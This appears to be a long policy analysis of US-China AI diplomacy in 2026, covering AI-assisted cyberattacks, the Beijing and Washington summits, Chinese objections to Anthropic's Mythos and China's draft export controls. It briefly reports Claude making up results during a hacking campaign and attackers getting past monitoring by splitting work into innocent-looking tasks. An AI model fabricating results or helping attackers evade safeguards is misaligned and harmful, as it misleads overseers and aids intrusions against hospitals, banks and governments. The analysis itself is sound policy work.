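Hackers could be carrying out many AI-assisted attacks even if only a few are known. Nobody knows what share of these attacks is detected or traced to a model, but suppose, for illustration, that hackers carry out 1,000 in a year, victims detect one in ten, and investigators can prove a model's involvement in one in 20 of those. The public then hears of five. If the number of attacks doubles the next year but the detection rate halves because the models have become stealthier, the public again hears of five.

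The damage from a single attack is a poor measure of uplift, which depends on what the hackers could have done without the model. The French attacks spoiled food in hundreds of stores, but if the Iranian unit could have done the same by hand in a few more days, the model's uplift would be those few days. The breach of a Medicare statistics page did little damage, but the agent needed no human skill, which could matter a great deal to an unskilled attacker.

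Hackers automated much of their work long before they had frontier models, so the comparison should take those earlier tools into account. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning system that a Chinese contractor had run since 2018 for clients including the Ministry of State Security and the army. People wrote QScan, and the group behind it broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. An AI agent that scans thousands of machines adds little for a group that already has such a system, but it would be much more useful to a gang that couldn't build one.

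The evidence so far is stronger for an increase in the volume of attacks than in the skill of attackers. The group that used Claude needed less human time per target, and the groups TeamT5 described attacked more often. All of them were established groups, and the one that used Claude relied on familiar tools. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now mount large attacks of this kind, but it describes the group in its own case as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so that case doesn't show this.

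The Claude campaign also predates the models that most worry governments. In September 2025, Claude made up results and needed regular checking, whereas a year later GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's protected network unaided in every run. Attackers using a model that capable might achieve far more than the 2025 group did, especially once an open model reaches that level. To measure the difference, investigators would have to follow the same groups over time and count successful break-ins rather than attempts. Victims seldom publish those figures, and many don't know they have been breached.

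## The Beijing summit of May 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, though neither the White House's list of results nor China's account of the meeting mentioned the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, which does not cover what the two governments do to each other.

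### Earlier agreements

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which neither country meant to give up. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. The decline didn't last, and in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

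The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, two years to the day before Trump and Xi sat down in Beijing. The two sides sent mismatched delegations, and the talks achieved little. A few months later the United States held an international meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and didn't invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

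In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither made his restraint depend on the other's. Each government already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. That made the statement easy to agree on, but this approach works only where both sides already want the same thing.

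The Geneva talks never had a second round. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior Trump officials had openly mocked the idea of AI safety. He thinks they began to take it seriously when Anthropic briefed them on Mythos.

### Why the Treasury took the lead

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of America's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do and were protecting their systems.

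Regulators classify all the banks they summoned as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could endanger the rest. A cyberattack could cause such a failure even if every bank's loans were sound. Banks owe each other money every day, so one that cannot make its payments leaves others short. A flaw in software that several banks use could also expose them all to attack at once. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

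Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", but the company had presented the restriction as its own decision. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their vulnerabilities and planned to do the same with regional and community banks.

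The Treasury cared about Mythos because it was concerned about the banks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives two reasons why it also ended up handling AI diplomacy with China. David Sacks had given up his post as White House AI adviser in March, and Bessent already ran the economic negotiations with Beijing, in which the trade teams had begun to discuss AI. The Treasury therefore had a working channel to China, but much less technical expertise than the Commerce Department and the NSA, which employ the American government's testers.

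On 24 April a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the summit agenda. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering regular talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. China had not chosen his counterpart, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*, though Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had been involved. Asked about the report the next day, China's Foreign Ministry had no information to give.

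According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the newspaper's sources expected the talks to cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. When Bessent described the plan a week later, he mentioned only keeping models from non-state groups, the topic that would require the fewest concessions from either government.

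### What each government announced

Bessent gave the fullest account in a CNBC interview on 14 May. He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor quoted him. He thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said the United States would build its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

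His explanation of China's interest is doubtful. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that the American side seemed to be the one pushing the topic. Washington had a reason to push it, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that Chinese developers were only six to 12 months behind Mythos. Geopolitechs argues that if the United States restricted such models and China did not, criminals could get them from China.

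Trump was vaguer when he spoke to reporters on the flight home on 15 May. He said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked which guardrails he meant, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." A reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Trump replied, "Could be." The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that the two sides signed nothing on AI.

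| Date | Account | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | China's readout of the presidents' talks | Nothing |
| 14 May | Bessent's interview with CNBC | A protocol on best practices, to keep models from non-state actors |
| 15 May | Trump's remarks to reporters | Possible cooperation on unspecified guardrails |
| 15 May | Briefing by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi | Nothing |
| 17 May | White House fact sheet | Nothing |
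| 19 May | China's Foreign Ministry, answering a question | An agreement to hold talks between the two governments |

Bessent counted the AI protocol among the summit's three "most important achievements", along with the agreements on trade and investment, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry, and announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but no AI protocol. The White House wrote it mainly for workers, farmers and industry, which may explain the omission, although it also covers Iran and North Korea.

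China was just as quiet about AI at first. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists areas for more cooperation, including health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, but not AI. Wang Yi's long briefing the next day covered Taiwan, Ukraine and a plan to bring 50,000 young Americans to China, and also left out AI. On 19 May, in reply to a journalist's question, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

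Both governments therefore acknowledged that they would talk, so that commitment is fairly solid even without a joint text. Only Bessent described a protocol against non-state actors. Guo spoke more broadly of developing AI and improving its governance, which could include almost any issue, even China's complaints about American chip controls.

### Criminals as a shared enemy

Bessent's choice of topic didn't require either president to accuse the other or promise to give anything up, because hackers who rob banks or close hospitals are criminals in both countries. The Fudan University researchers call it "a mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat", which moved the discussion away from military and intelligence rivalry.

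Trump told reporters he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi in Beijing, and Xi had apparently raised American ones in reply. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. A reporter then asked about code that China had placed in American infrastructure for use in a conflict. Trump called it "very possible" and said he had told the Chinese, "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about".

The exchange shows how much a focus on non-state actors leaves out. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that American officials were still worried about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. The NSA had Mythos by April. A protocol like the one Bessent described would restrict neither Volt Typhoon nor the NSA. If hostile states are behind most attacks on American infrastructure, as the NCSC's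 chief believes they are in Britain, the protocol would not cover most of those attacks.

Leaving states out was defensible. Neither president was going to give up spying, and a summit that tried to end it would probably have agreed on nothing. The 2015 agreement also left espionage alone. It covered only commercial theft, which it may have reduced for a few years.

But the 2015 agreement restricted what the two governments did, whereas this one would be aimed at people outside both governments. It also depends on distinguishing those people from government actors, which is hard with contractors like the one behind QScan. Washington would treat an attack by such a firm as an act of the Chinese government, while Beijing could call it the work of criminals and offer to help investigate.

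It is also unclear whether China fears non-state hackers as much as the United States does. Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them, while China's leaders worry about domestic groups and about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed because he thinks the Communist Party constantly plans for the worst case. Some Chinese experts share the American concern. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote two days before the summit that AI was extending cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors.

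### A gang with an open-weight model

Suppose a ransomware gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, rents servers to run it, and attacks hospitals in Ohio and Chengdu. Both governments want to stop the gang, so this should be an easy case for the protocol.

The protocol's stated purpose is to stop such groups from getting the models. Anthropic was already restricting Mythos without China's help, but the gang has its own copy of an open model. To prevent that, the Chinese government would have had to stop the developer from publishing the weights or make it remove the model's dangerous capabilities first.

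MacCarthy and Schonander advise American negotiators not to ask for this. Nearly all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would suspect the United States of using safety talks to hold back China's industry. The request would also be awkward for Washington, because the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encourages open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander instead propose joint research on safeguards that survive in an open model, a problem nobody has solved. That research may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop this gang.

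The rented servers are a better place to intervene. The two governments could get hosting companies in their countries to verify customers who want enough computing power to run a large model. To stop the gang from moving to a host elsewhere, Washington and Beijing would have to press other countries to adopt the same checks. They might also have to give each other the names of suspicious customers, which both would be reluctant to do.

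After the attack, the two sides could share what they had learned. Kyle Chan, a China expert at the Brookings Institution, argues in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that even narrow information-sharing would help them recognise recurring tactics and build defences. Their police could also pursue the gang together. China's readout already names law enforcement as an area for more cooperation, so they wouldn't have to wait for an AI protocol.

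The most useful information to share would be the flaw that let the gang in, if the NSA or its Chinese counterpart already knew about it. But either agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, so having a common enemy doesn't remove the conflict between the two states.

Bessent's protocol is therefore weakest on open models such as Kimi K3, where the United States most needs China's help. By late July, Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, according to Quartz (2026). Such limits would do more than anything Bessent had described to keep future models from the gang. Yet Xi had just told an AI conference in Shanghai that China was the leading champion of open-source AI.

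### The case for talks and the doubts

Writing on the eve of the summit, Singer wanted the two countries to start with how to test models for extreme risks. He argued that China now took these risks more seriously than it had in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

Sheehan gives a more self-interested reason. Chinese developers test far less for extreme risks than American ones do, partly because they spend so much effort complying with their government's other rules. If American advice led them to test more, the United States would be safer even if China promised nothing in return. But learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it. Singer would therefore let the two sides discuss how to organise a test, but not the prompts that get sensitive information out of a model or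 the specialist knowledge that testers add.

Former officials had limited hopes for the summit and disagreed about what to ask for. Gewirtz expected the presidents to agree that AI matters and leave the rest to others. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject that as too close to arms control. They want each side to share its methods and then do what it thinks right, regardless of what the other does.

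Their version is easier to achieve, but it has the same limits as the 2024 nuclear statement. It can help governments take precautions they already favour, but it gives China no reason to keep an open model's weights private when its developers want to publish them. Only a bargain like McGuire's might provide one. China's obvious request in return would be advanced chips, which Singer would refuse.

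In Congress, the disagreement didn't follow party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the talks and that Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was cautiously open to them. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, thought the talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property.

Chinese scholars mostly favoured talks but distrusted American motives. On the day of Bessent's interview, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined on its own, in a translation by AI Safety in China. Bessent's promise to export American values sounds much like what she was warning against. But she supported exchanges on safety incidents and methods for evaluating models, provided they were reciprocal. Xiao Qian also preferred narrow topics and called a sweeping agreement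 unrealistic. One of her reasons was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

Other Chinese objections concern what the United States would do with an agreement. Geopolitechs reports worries that joint testing could be used to spy on Chinese developers, and that a later Congress or president might abandon American commitments while citing China's disclosures against Beijing. Another suspicion is that Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Bessent had said the reverse, that the United States could talk because it was so far ahead, but either account would give Beijing reason to think that the offer depended on the size of the American lead.

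The choice of negotiators threatened to cause trouble again. In July MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. He would be closer to Bessent in rank than a technical official would. But neither man could compare test results, so both sides would need to bring people who could. If the Chinese raised chips again, as they had in Geneva, Bessent would be the wrong person to ask, because the Commerce Department handled approvals of chip sales. He had told CNBC that he knew nothing about the reported approval of Nvidia sales to around ten Chinese companies.

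Bessent had said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. China never publicly confirmed that timetable, and by late July the two governments were planning the talks for September.

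## China's objection to Mythos

On 4 August 2026, seven weeks before President Xi was due in Washington, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a potential weapon against their country. Over the next six weeks, a state media account, the Foreign Ministry and the head of the Ministry of State Security publicly criticised American AI, though only the security minister is known to have named Mythos. In October, China proposed export controls on AI hacking technology.

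### What Bloomberg's sources said

OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* carries the opening of a Bloomberg report. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Chinese officials were worried about the cyber capabilities of Mythos and other American frontier models, and saw the potential for "an offensive weapon". The officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access "for normal purposes".

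The two complaints are compatible, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for a bank that wants to fix them. But "normal purposes" is vague. Anthropic doesn't let Chinese companies use any of its models, so the officials may have wanted to use them to search Chinese software for flaws, or only to do ordinary programming and office work.

Bloomberg also described possible countermeasures that China was preparing in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to do over distillation. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, the options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. They were not a response to Mythos, and China had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or any other American developer.

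According to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the report, sanctions would probably have little effect on Anthropic at first because it does no business in China. Beijing can do more harm to other companies. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms it accuses of supporting the Chinese military, and Beijing responded with export controls on two American rare-earth companies.

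Bloomberg's anonymous sources may have been well informed, but they may also have had a purpose in talking. They said China wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's visit, which would be a good reason to pass on a complaint privately instead of through a spokesperson. The part of the complaint about weapons became more credible in September, when the security minister made a similar point under his own name. The evidence for the request for access still comes only from the unnamed sources.

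### What China said openly

On Sunday 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out the terms for talks in a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account frequently signals official policy thinking. Beijing can disown such a post more easily than a ministry's statement, so it is a convenient way to try out a demand.

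According to Bloomberg, the post ruled out "substantive" talks until Washington showed that American developers face equal requirements on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for the two sides to agree on where security threats end and ordinary technological competition begins. Otherwise, it argued, China would be accepting an order partly defined by American companies.

The demand for equal rules had some basis. China requires AI services offered to the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, while in August the American government relied on a voluntary framework that it refused to publish. But Chinese developers test far less for extreme risks than American ones do, so common rules would have meant new work for them too.

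The post also accused Claude of covertly monitoring users and transmitting website domains without permission. The passages Bloomberg quotes contain no evidence for these claims and don't mention Mythos's hacking ability.

Two weeks later, on 14 September, the Foreign Ministry responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, and had called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. But he also thought that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The article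 doesn't report any mention of Mythos in his reply.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in a mid-September article for the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into attack paths and complete complex hacking tasks. He wrote that this posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

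Hacking was one of six AI risks Chen listed. He began with threats to political and ideological security, such as people using AI to spread political rumours cheaply. He also included American technology controls and the effect of AI on military operations.

Both models Chen cited as examples were at least four months old, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already released newer ones. Each company offered its model only to users it had approved. Chen also criticised "closed-source ecosystems", so the restricted access may have worried him as well as the models' skill. Or he may have chosen the two models because they were well known.

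### The October export controls

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, which they have revised several times since 2001. The Commerce Ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November.

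The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies, including the use of AI to generate malicious code and mutate it, which means altering it so that security software no longer recognises it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other banned items, including the core technology of large models trained on China's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government functions. Foreigners who obtained these might learn Chinese secrets, whereas the malware technology would help them attack any country.

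The other 26 technologies, including AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, would be restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence. The ministries didn't explain why they treated vulnerability discovery more leniently than malware generation. A likely reason is that defenders need to find flaws but have much less use for new malware.

The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the AI controls were needed for security because attackers could use technology such as malware generation against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get around national security defences. The spokesperson added that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could harm both China and the rest of humanity if they obtained it, and said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

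That reason resembles the one Bessent gave in May for wanting talks with China. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft appeared as the two countries were making progress in their AI talks and on a channel for reporting incidents. But that reason can't explain the whole list, which includes perovskite solar panels, a technology of little use to hackers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as an effort to keep technology that China considers vital to its competition with Washington, and the mix of industries supports that reading.

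Most Chinese AI technology could still leave the country freely under the controls, according to Xinhua. Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China supports, would get extra help with exports for training and technology sharing.

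Because of these exemptions, the draft would probably do little to restrict the open models that worry Washington. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, less than three weeks after the announcement. If the controls had been in force, Moonshot could probably have relied on the automatic licence for open source. A banned technology presumably couldn't get any licence, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model, not a malware generator. Models can gain hacking skill by learning ordinary programming, so it is hard to say when a general model counts as "vulnerability discovery" technology.

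A registration requirement applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting the listed technologies must first register and state who will receive them, where, and for what use. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the rule covers them. The government also wants to be told when the owner of such technology comes under foreign ownership.

### How the Chinese and American controls differ

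The Chinese draft and the American order of June 2026 both treat AI hacking ability as something a government may keep from foreigners, but they define exports differently. The American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models | 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI |
| Foreigners using a model over the internet | Licence required | Not covered |
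| Running a model on computers abroad | Licence required | Licence required for restricted technology, automatic on a company's own foreign cloud |
| Danger cited | Military intelligence services of China, Russia and other countries | Non-state actors and malicious entities |
| Procedure | Private letter, effective at once | Public draft with a month for comments, plus immediate registration |

The Chinese draft would require an export licence only when restricted technology leaves China. A Brazilian company could pay to use a Chinese model over the internet without either side needing a licence, because the company would receive only the model's answers. The US Commerce Department took much the same view in its older guidance on cloud software, before it required a licence for any foreigner to use Anthropic's models.

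The Chinese rule is easier for companies to follow because they don't have to check their users' nationality. It also lets them keep foreign customers. But it would not stop a foreign criminal from using a hosted Chinese model to find flaws. China would have to rely on the developer's safeguards and monitoring to prevent this.

The draft is consistent with the complaint Bloomberg reported in August. China would let foreigners use its models for ordinary work while keeping some of the underlying technology in China, and its officials reportedly wondered why Anthropic didn't do the same. The draft is harder to reconcile with Chen's objection in September that foreign export controls were a risk to China, since his government proposed its own controls a month later.

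Chinese officials had been considering limits for months. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, says they discussed restricting access to the country's best models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. At the time, China was worried about what Mythos could do, and the United States was tightening control over Anthropic's models, which became an argument for China to restrict its own.

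### Why Anthropic and Washington refuse access

Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, seven months before it announced Mythos. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models for military purposes or to train competitors. The refusal was therefore part of a wider policy, not a response to Mythos's hacking capabilities.

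In late July 2026, Amodei warned that advanced Chinese AI could threaten America's military superiority or deepen repression inside China, according to InternetUA. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Alibaba had not responded to the accusation by the end of August.

Washington's reasons overlap with Anthropic's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger of military intelligence services getting the models when he ordered the company to obtain licences in June. Commerce lifted that order at the end of the month, but Chinese companies still can't use the models because of Anthropic's own policy.

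Chinese officials have grounds to doubt that the distinction means much. On 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". Anthropic will struggle to convince China that its restrictions are only about safety while it lobbies the US government to hold China back.

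American officials also have good reason to worry about what China would do with the model. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi describe a "sophisticated hacking apparatus" that China built to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. Leaked documents reported by Recorded Future News appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. Chen's article did not mention China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

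China's hacking record makes it a poor advocate of restraint and is a strong argument against giving it Mythos. But the record doesn't refute the claim that the United States could use Mythos against China, which depends on the model's abilities and American intentions. China's hacking may increase the danger by giving Washington more reason to retaliate. Trump told reporters in May that the United States hacks China too.

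### How restriction can look like stockpiling

Anthropic presents its restricted release as a head start for defenders. A Chinese official can see the same arrangement as giving American organisations, including the NSA, a tool for finding flaws while denying that tool to China. This difference becomes a security dilemma only if several other conditions hold.

China mostly cannot tell defensive work from preparation for an attack, because the NSA decides in secret whether to report a flaw or exploit it. Chinese officials also cannot check the extent of the agency's reported offensive use of Mythos.

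China must also get less protection from the arrangement than the United States does. Suppose Mythos could find 100 serious flaws in software that both countries use, and 100 more in software made and used only in China. If American partners fix the shared flaws, Chinese users can install the updates and become safer too. But the partners have no reason to search the Chinese software, while the NSA does. Because Chinese defenders have no access to Mythos, China can expect no help from it with the flaws in that software, and the NSA could take its time looking for them.

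Officials in Beijing must then decide that they can't rely on American restraint, and much of what they hear supports that decision. In April, during Anthropic's talks with the White House, a source close to the negotiations told Axios that the government would be giving "a gift to China" if it did without Mythos. When Bloomberg asked about China's concerns in August, a White House spokesperson said the administration was working to widen America's lead. Both speakers treated the model as an asset in a contest with China, though neither threatened an attack.

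The dilemma becomes mutual when China's response alarms Washington. In June, Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and announced a Chinese equivalent named Tulongfeng. According to *China claims to have developed AI 'cyber nuclear weapon'* (Titcomb, 2026), the system could be used to hack Western companies and governments. The Pentagon links Qihoo to the Chinese military, so American officials are unlikely to accept Tulongfeng as purely defensive, just as Chinese officials don't accept that Mythos is.

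The argument is mostly sound, but access to Mythos matters less than it implies. Chinese companies were already building strong models for commercial and security reasons before Anthropic restricted Mythos, and they would have continued even if it had been on general sale. The Chinese and US governments also want hacking tools for ordinary spying, whether or not they fear each other's. Restricting Mythos probably sped up the rivalry without causing it.

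### What would happen if China had access

If Anthropic let a large Chinese bank use Mythos on Anthropic's own computers and under monitoring, the bank could search its own software for flaws and repair them before criminals found them. Foreign banks that deal with it would also be safer, and Beijing would have less to object to.

US officials would have to assume that whatever the bank found could reach Chinese intelligence. Since 2021 China has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The bank's staff could also use the model to look for flaws in American software. Monitoring would catch some of this, but the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by splitting its work into tasks that looked innocent.

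The arrangement might not reassure Beijing either. To have its systems checked, the bank would need to send its code to an American company, which would then have a record of the bank's weaknesses. Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that China worries about American AI companies collecting customer data and sharing it with the US government or military. Reports that Anthropic's engineers work inside the NSA would probably add to that worry.

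China could avoid that problem by running its own copy of Mythos, but Anthropic would have to hand over the weights. With the weights, China could remove the safeguards, use the model against anyone, and keep it permanently. Hardly any American government would agree to this, and refusing would be the right decision.

Letting Chinese companies use Anthropic's public model Fable 5 for everyday programming would carry less risk of attacks than giving them Mythos, because Fable 5 has filters that block many hacking requests. However, this access would make distillation easier and might help Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic's case for refusing them ordinary use therefore depends more on keeping an American lead than on preventing cyberattacks.

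### What keeping China out achieves

Excluding China from Mythos gives defenders elsewhere more time, but only if the exclusion works and similar models are slow to appear. Anthropic's wider ban has had serious gaps. In September the company reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude for what it called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group found several zero-days in a major security product. Mythos should be easier to guard because Anthropic chooses its users individually, while anyone can open an ordinary account under a false name.

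Even a perfect ban would be effective only briefly, since AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill. Zhou claimed to have matched Mythos sooner than that, though he conceded that his system was less powerful by itself and needed Qihoo's other technology to match it. His claim is plausible in principle, because tests after the Mythos announcement showed that success in finding flaws depends heavily on the system around a model. However, Zhou sells security products, and he offered no public test of his claim.

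The ban also leaves Chinese hospitals and banks easier to attack, which would help criminals as well as the NSA. An American government might not mind if only the NSA benefited, but a gang that learns to break into Chinese hospitals can use the same methods on American ones.

Some Chinese researchers take the ban as a reason to build faster. In a September blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu of the developer DeepSeek argued that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He said he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". He reached the same conclusion as the officials, though he was writing mainly about jobs and the power of a few companies rather than cyberattacks.

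These conditions make it harder to ask for cooperation on safety. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that China would want to know what such cooperation looks like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) cites an American complaint that China used earlier AI talks mainly "to gather information about the United States".

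On balance, refusing China access to Mythos is safer for the United States than granting it, because access would give Chinese intelligence a better tool without removing Beijing's suspicion. Washington and Anthropic could still share some of what the model finds. If Anthropic used Mythos to search widely used Chinese software for flaws and reported them privately to the software's makers, it would help protect Chinese hospitals without giving China the model. Chinese officials would have a reason to take the reports seriously, because fixing the flaws would close off some of the NSA's access to Chinese systems.

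## The Washington and Shenzhen summits

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. By the end of that week Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Washington, and both governments had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then neither government had publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would receive a warning, or whether the recipient would have to reply.

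### The proposal in New York

Four days before the New York talks ended, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". He expected to discuss both open- and closed-weight models. Open-weight models had been the weakest point of the plan he described in May, which aimed only to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

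He spent the weekend in talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that also covered trade and rare earths. On Sunday evening, in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, he told reporters about the proposed "notification mechanism". According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he argued that the world's two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency", as in any other cross-border activity.

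Chinese accounts gave less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the weekend's exchanges as candid and constructive but does not mention a notification mechanism. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue in New York, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

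That arrangement attached the AI talks to an established meeting, but it also exposed them to trade disputes. At the Washington summit, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. Neither side mentioned American controls on chip exports in its published account of the New York talks.

### What the two governments published in Washington

Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic, but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

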